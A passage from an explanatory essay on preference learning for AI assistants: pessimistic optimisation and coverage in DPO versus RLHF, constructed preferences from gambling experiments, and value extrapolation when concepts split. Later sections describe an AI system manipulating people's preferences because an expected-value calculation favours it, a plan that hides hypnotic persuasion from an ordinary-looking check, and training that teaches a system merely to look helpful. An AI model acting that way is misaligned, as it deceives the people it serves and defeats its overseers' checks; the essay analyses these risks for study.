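signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that answer).

They estimate an answer's noise variance from the width of its interval, and the signal variance by subtracting the average noise from the variance of the group's scores. If the padded answer has a very wide interval, its influence shrinks almost to zero. But the formula still measures every score from the unweighted mean, which the padded answer has raised to 9, so training would still discourage the helpful answer.

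This method also differs from pessimism in that it removes the influence of an uncertain answer with a high score without moving that score below the others. Pan and colleagues haven't reported results from policies trained this way, so the method's effect on overoptimisation is unknown.

### Coverage without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model. The reward gap it implies between two answers is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds between them. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty need different amounts of coverage, although DPO is derived from the same objective and some researchers described the two as equivalent.

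The difference comes from which answers the KL penalty applies to. In reinforcement learning, it applies to new answers that the policy generates throughout training. DPO only adjusts probabilities to fit answers already in the dataset, so nothing directly limits the probability it gives to other answers.

Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third 0%. People like the first two equally, so the best policy keeps the 50–50 split. Another policy gives the first two 30% each and the third 40%. This lowers the probabilities of both compared answers by the same factor, so the implied gap between them is still zero. DPO's loss is therefore the same for both policies, although the second has an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

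Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference policy's answers to cover those of every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence from the reference policy, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. If no score is larger than R in absolute value, the trained policy's divergence is at most 2R/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

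This limit can be very loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100, which still allows enormous density ratios. Song and colleagues also conjecture that a KL penalty isn't pessimistic enough to succeed when the data cover only the best policy. Rashidinejad and Tian object that the counterexample to DPO relies on events whose probability approaches zero, and offer their own three-option cases as more realistic. The theorem's practical importance is therefore uncertain, but its explanation of DPO's weakness applies to any method that checks the policy only on a fixed set of answers.

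Hybrid training addresses this weakness without new labels. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, combines DPO's loss on the recorded comparisons with a KL penalty on answers the current policy has just generated. They compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two small models and three random seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
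| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO while staying closer to the reference policy. In published results for the same task, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model still had higher win rates than HyPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions, HyPO's improvement over DPO was smaller (30.7% compared with 28.4% on a length-corrected test).

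The new answers have no preference labels, so hybrid training can't correct a mistaken weight on caution. Its KL penalty can only stop the policy from drifting towards very cautious answers that the reference policy would rarely write. If the reference policy writes them often, the penalty will do little to prevent them.

### What pessimism gives up

Pessimism often rejects options that are probably better. In the running example, the estimates without a prior imply about a 73% chance that people prefer three extra units of caution to three extra units of detail, but the pessimistic rule chooses detail. If the fitted weights are right, that choice loses 3.30 − 1.22 = 2.08. A developer might accept this for an assistant that could do serious harm, but it is harder to justify for one that recommends films.

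The robot in the lava experiment has the same problem. It would also avoid an unfamiliar surface that was safer than dirt, because its designer's reward provides no evidence about that surface either. Avoidance looked good in the experiment partly because the terrain the designer forgot was dangerous.

Extrapolation can also be correct. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the dataset doesn't contain the best one. Suppose people prefer the mixed answer to the one it is compared with. A linear policy fitted to that comparison will rank the uncompared answer higher still. If the two fitted weights differ by 2, the probability of the uncompared answer rises from 33% to 67%, while that of the mixed answer falls to 24%, even though people preferred it. When the linear assumption is right, the developer wants this result, and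 a method that confined the policy to the compared answers would prevent it.

Which choice counts as cautious also depends on the baseline. The calculation for three extra units assumed a baseline answer without them, so adding caution was the risky change. Suppose a health service instead uses its nurses' answers, which already contain three units of caution, as the baseline. Removing those units has an estimated effect of −3.30 and the same penalty of 6, for a pessimistic score of −9.30. The policy will now keep the warnings, even though the labels are the same. Rashidinejad and Tian suggest using the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline because this tends to improve coverage. For a medical assistant, the developer should also check that the baseline is safe, since the method will treat staying close to it as safe.

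The penalty shrinks as the developer collects more labels. If 15 of the 20 extra comparisons on caution favour it, the penalty for three units falls from 6 to 1. The pessimistic score rises from −2.70 to 2.30, and the cautious answer again scores highest. But a pessimistic policy that avoids cautious answers will rarely produce the pairs needed for these comparisons. The developer therefore has to write or sample cautious answers deliberately and have people judge them before any user sees them.

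## Cases in which people have no settled preference

Collecting more judgements on very cautious answers will reveal how much caution people want if they already have a preference. But some people may never have thought about it, and may form a preference only when someone asks. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. They may depend on how the developer asks, so a different question could have produced a different preference. The labels look the same whether people already had a preference or formed one while answering.

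### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout. One bet in each pair was likely to win a small amount, and the other offered a small chance of a larger prize. People chose the bet they would rather play, and later named a price for each bet separately. If both answers came from one underlying preference, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

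*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) then repeated the experiment for real money in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet had 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3. The long shot had 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Both were worth 7 chips on average. Players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and the dealer then made a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the player had to play it. Under this rule, players do best by naming what the bet is worth to them.

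The table shows the results for bets that win money on average, from 53 games by 44 players.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 44 | 185 | 229 |
| Chose the long shot | 25 | 230 | 255 |

When players chose the safer bet, they then priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal happened only 10% of the time.

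A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices scores the long shot 0.11 above the safer bet (ln(255/229)), while one fitted to the prices scores it 1.79 above (ln(415/69)). If we treat the answers as independent, the standard errors are only 0.09 and 0.13. More data would make both estimates more precise without bringing them together.

Indifference doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Of the 173 students in the first 1971 experiment, 65% never described a preference as "slight". On a four-point scale, students who chose the safer bet rated their preference about as strong when they later reversed it (3.10) as when they didn't (3.06). A wish to keep gambling might explain high selling prices, so the casino experiment also included bets that lose money on average. In those bets, the long shot had the larger possible loss, and players who had chosen it put a lower value on it than on the safer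 bet 85 times out of 112.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down too little, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

The table fits three explanations. The players may have preferred the safer bet and priced badly, preferred the long shot and chosen badly, or had no preference between the bets until someone asked. In 1972, Lichtenstein and Slovic still wrote that rough strategies can "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that such a system exists.

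A developer can at least test whether the method of asking affects the preferences people report. To measure how much weight people give to caution, one random group could compare pairs of answers while another rates the same answers one at a time. If caution wins 75% of the time with one method and 60% with the other, about 150 labels per method would usually reveal the difference. Thousands of labels collected with only one method would give a precise estimate but would not reveal this difference. Agreement between the methods is reassuring but not conclusive, because both could bias judgments in the same direction.

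### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes

To choose between the three explanations, an observer must judge which of the players' answers were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't make that judgement from behaviour alone, even if they know exactly what a person would do in every situation.

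A person can be modelled as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Consider a nurse who nearly always adds a warning to her answers. The table lists five explanations.

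| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To protect patients | Sensibly, with some human biases |
| To harm patients | By the same process, but with the reward's sign reversed |
| Nothing | She behaves as observed whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what she does in each situation | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

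All five predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her in new ones can't rule any of them out. The running example has the same ambiguity. The Boltzmann rule multiplies the gap between two scores by a coefficient β, so β = 1 with a caution weight of 1.10 predicts that 75% of people will choose the more cautious answer, and so does β = −1 with a weight of −1.10. Developers exclude the second reading by assuming that β is positive, which no number of comparisons could establish.

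Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The last three explanations in the table need only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the simplest possible. The harmful explanation differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

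The sensible explanation probably needs a much longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If describing the nurse's biases took 100 extra bits (an invented figure), the sensible explanation would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable than one that leaves out what she wants.

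Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They point out that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. The argument about the minus signs holds in any language in which reversing a sign is easy, so it is harder to avoid by choosing a different language.

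Inferring a preference also requires what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. If we assume that choices are more reliable than prices, the casino players are nearly indifferent on average, but if we assume the reverse, they strongly prefer the long shot. Assuming that a real preference should survive a change of method leaves the matter unsettled. The data can't show which assumption is right, though once someone has made one, the data can help a lot with the rest of the inference.

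Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help us infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards will probably beat his. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same action. We could tell which goal she has if we knew whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that we can tell which step in her thinking is which.

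People constantly infer each other's preferences and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must already share normative assumptions. Inferring preferences is therefore possible, but each inference depends partly on assumptions that no dataset could supply.

### When a concept comes apart

People can share all these assumptions and still face a case that their values don't cover. Stuart Armstrong uses the term model splintering for what happens when the features that defined a concept stop occurring together. Honour, one of his examples, has meant reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and the right to go first, and people in an honour culture would probably have been sure it was a single thing. An old instruction to increase people's honour doesn't settle what to do when integrity and reputation conflict.

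Caution could split into separate features in the same way. Suppose all the labels came from people with a doctor nearby, for whom seeing a professional also meant getting reliable help soon. The health service then offers the assistant to patients who live a day's travel from a clinic. Because the referral and the quick help always occurred together in the training data, we can't tell from the labels whether the weight of 1.10 belongs to the referral, to the quick help or partly to each.

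New comparisons would normally show which of the two features people care about, but here people may not have decided. Their answers might depend on whether the question mentions the journey or the risk of staying at home. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension to new circumstances and sometimes several.

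He calls cases without a clear answer morally underdefined. A historical example is the secession crisis before the American Civil War. The US constitution seemed to rule out secession but didn't specify whether the president could prevent it. James Buchanan concluded that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to do so. Both could appeal to precedent. A future example is an imperfect computer copy of a person's brain, which might let people escape death but with lost memories or a subtly altered personality. Few people have a settled view of how much alteration would be acceptable.

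Armstrong, who credits discussions with Rebecca Gorman, argues from such cases that AI systems need value extrapolation, which means extending people's values to circumstances people didn't anticipate. A powerful system will change the world enough to create underdefined cases. Some of them will trade a huge possible good against a huge possible harm, so a wrong answer could be disastrous. A complete record of people's present values wouldn't contain the answer. He concludes that understanding value extrapolation is necessary, and almost sufficient, for making advanced AI safe.

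The argument for "necessary" assumes that a system can neither avoid these cases nor leave them to people. Both assumptions are doubtful, and critics have challenged them.

### Can a system stick to what people already accept?

*Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a follow-up post, discusses AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's proposal that an AI system should behave in ways, and with consequences, that typical people judge to be good. If a plan carries too much risk of being weird, the system should do nothing. For instance, it might act only if the plan has less than a 1% match with "causing destruction" and with "the supervisor wouldn't like this". Such a system would need to know much less about human values than one that ranks every possible future.

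The post objects that ordinary-looking behaviour can work in extraordinary ways. For example, the system might make a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, and choose a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that viewer. An observer would notice nothing unusual about the video or its result.

In the comments, Byrnes distinguishes two ways to build his system. In the first, people grade its actions and training rewards high grades, which he agrees might teach it merely to look helpful. He prefers the second, in which the system learns the concept of following norms and being helpful, for example from online videos, and checks its whole plan against that concept. The check would use the system's own understanding of the plan, including the reason for the colour scheme.

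This version answers the hypnosis objection if the check works, but it still involves extrapolation. Suppose the system simulates the viewer's reaction to 10,000 versions of the video and picks the most persuasive one. Many people accept that advertisers test different versions, but fewer have a view about doing this to one person with near-perfect predictions. Whether the plan follows norms is therefore itself underdefined, and answering that question requires extending the learned concept.

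The proposal makes the extrapolation easier because the system needs only to recognise a doubtful case and stop, without working out what people would want in it. This is an advantage where stopping is safe. It helps less where every option is new, which would often be true of a system that people ask to invent new technologies.

### Four responses and what they presuppose

The health service can avoid underdefined cases by limiting the assistant to patients with a clinic nearby. This works only if the system can identify the other cases. The earlier uncertainty estimates may not help, because a referral can have the same features wherever the patient lives. Refusing to answer must also be acceptable, which it may not be for a remote patient with chest pain. Pessimistic optimisation has a similar weakness when the safe baseline is in doubt.

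Another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, proposes that a well-motivated system should ask people what they want and give them useful information about the consequences. If their answer would depend on the wording of the question, the system should ask how they would like to be asked. If that doesn't help, he suggests choosing at random or taking an average. Asking presupposes that people can form a view worth following and that the system knows when a question matters. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* gives the example of a robot that wants to move six centimetres to the right. Asking permission is usually pointless, but vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall.

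The system also needs a reason not to exploit the wording of its questions. In the casino, someone who wanted people to favour the long shot could ask them to price the bets rather than choose between them, because people favoured it 86% of the time when pricing and 53% when choosing. Armstrong concludes that asking works well only when the system already knows a lot about people's values. A commenter replies that a human assistant can help someone, perhaps even an alien, without knowing how that person's values would extend to every case. Armstrong doubts this for a sufficiently alien mind, since the assistant would be projecting human assumptions onto it. The commenter suggests that the assistant first learn how the alien thinks, and be very conservative until then.

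The commenter's position seems more plausible for present language models. The models' training text contains many explanations of what people want and where they went wrong, and the developer can assume that many of these explanations are roughly right. This assumption is normative but fairly modest.

A third possibility is to act provisionally and defer to people's later judgement. The health service could refer remote patients for a year and then ask them whether that was right. This assumes that the decision is reversible, that experience improves people's judgement, and that the system hasn't shaped the judgement it defers to. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products.

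Their analysis implies that a system may manipulate people's preferences even when it is almost sure that the new preference isn't genuine. Suppose, using invented values, that satisfying people's original preference is worth 5, and that the system can instead give them a craving that is very easy to satisfy. The system thinks there is a 1% chance that the craving is what they really want, in which case satisfying it is worth 1,000. Otherwise, satisfying it is worth 2. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2 = 11.98, which is more than 5, so a system that maximises expected reward will manipulate them. Judgements can also shift without manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

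Finally, a system can learn people's meta-preferences, which are their views on how their values should be extended. *Reward splintering for AI design* lists examples such as consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism, simplicity and analogy with other values. For the remote patients, analogy might favour direct advice, since emergency telephone lines already give it, while conservatism might favour the usual referral. When meta-preferences leave several extensions open, the post suggests a conservative mix of them. One way to do this is to give each answer the lowest score it receives under any of those extensions, as in this invented example.

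| Answer | Score if caution means referral | Score if caution means prompt help | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the patient to the clinic | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain what to do at home | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Explain what to do at home and when to travel | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The third answer wins although it ranks highest under neither extension. But the method works only if the developer has thought of the plausible extensions and some answer does reasonably well under all of them. It also requires people's views about how to extend their values to be more settled than their views about the case itself. They may not be, since Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A developer should therefore test meta-preferences with differently worded questions too.

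If the answers still depend on the wording, somebody has to decide, and for remote patients that should probably be the health service together with the patients. The developer should record the result as a decision and keep it separate from the preference labels. Otherwise, later models will be trained on it as if it were evidence of what people already wanted.
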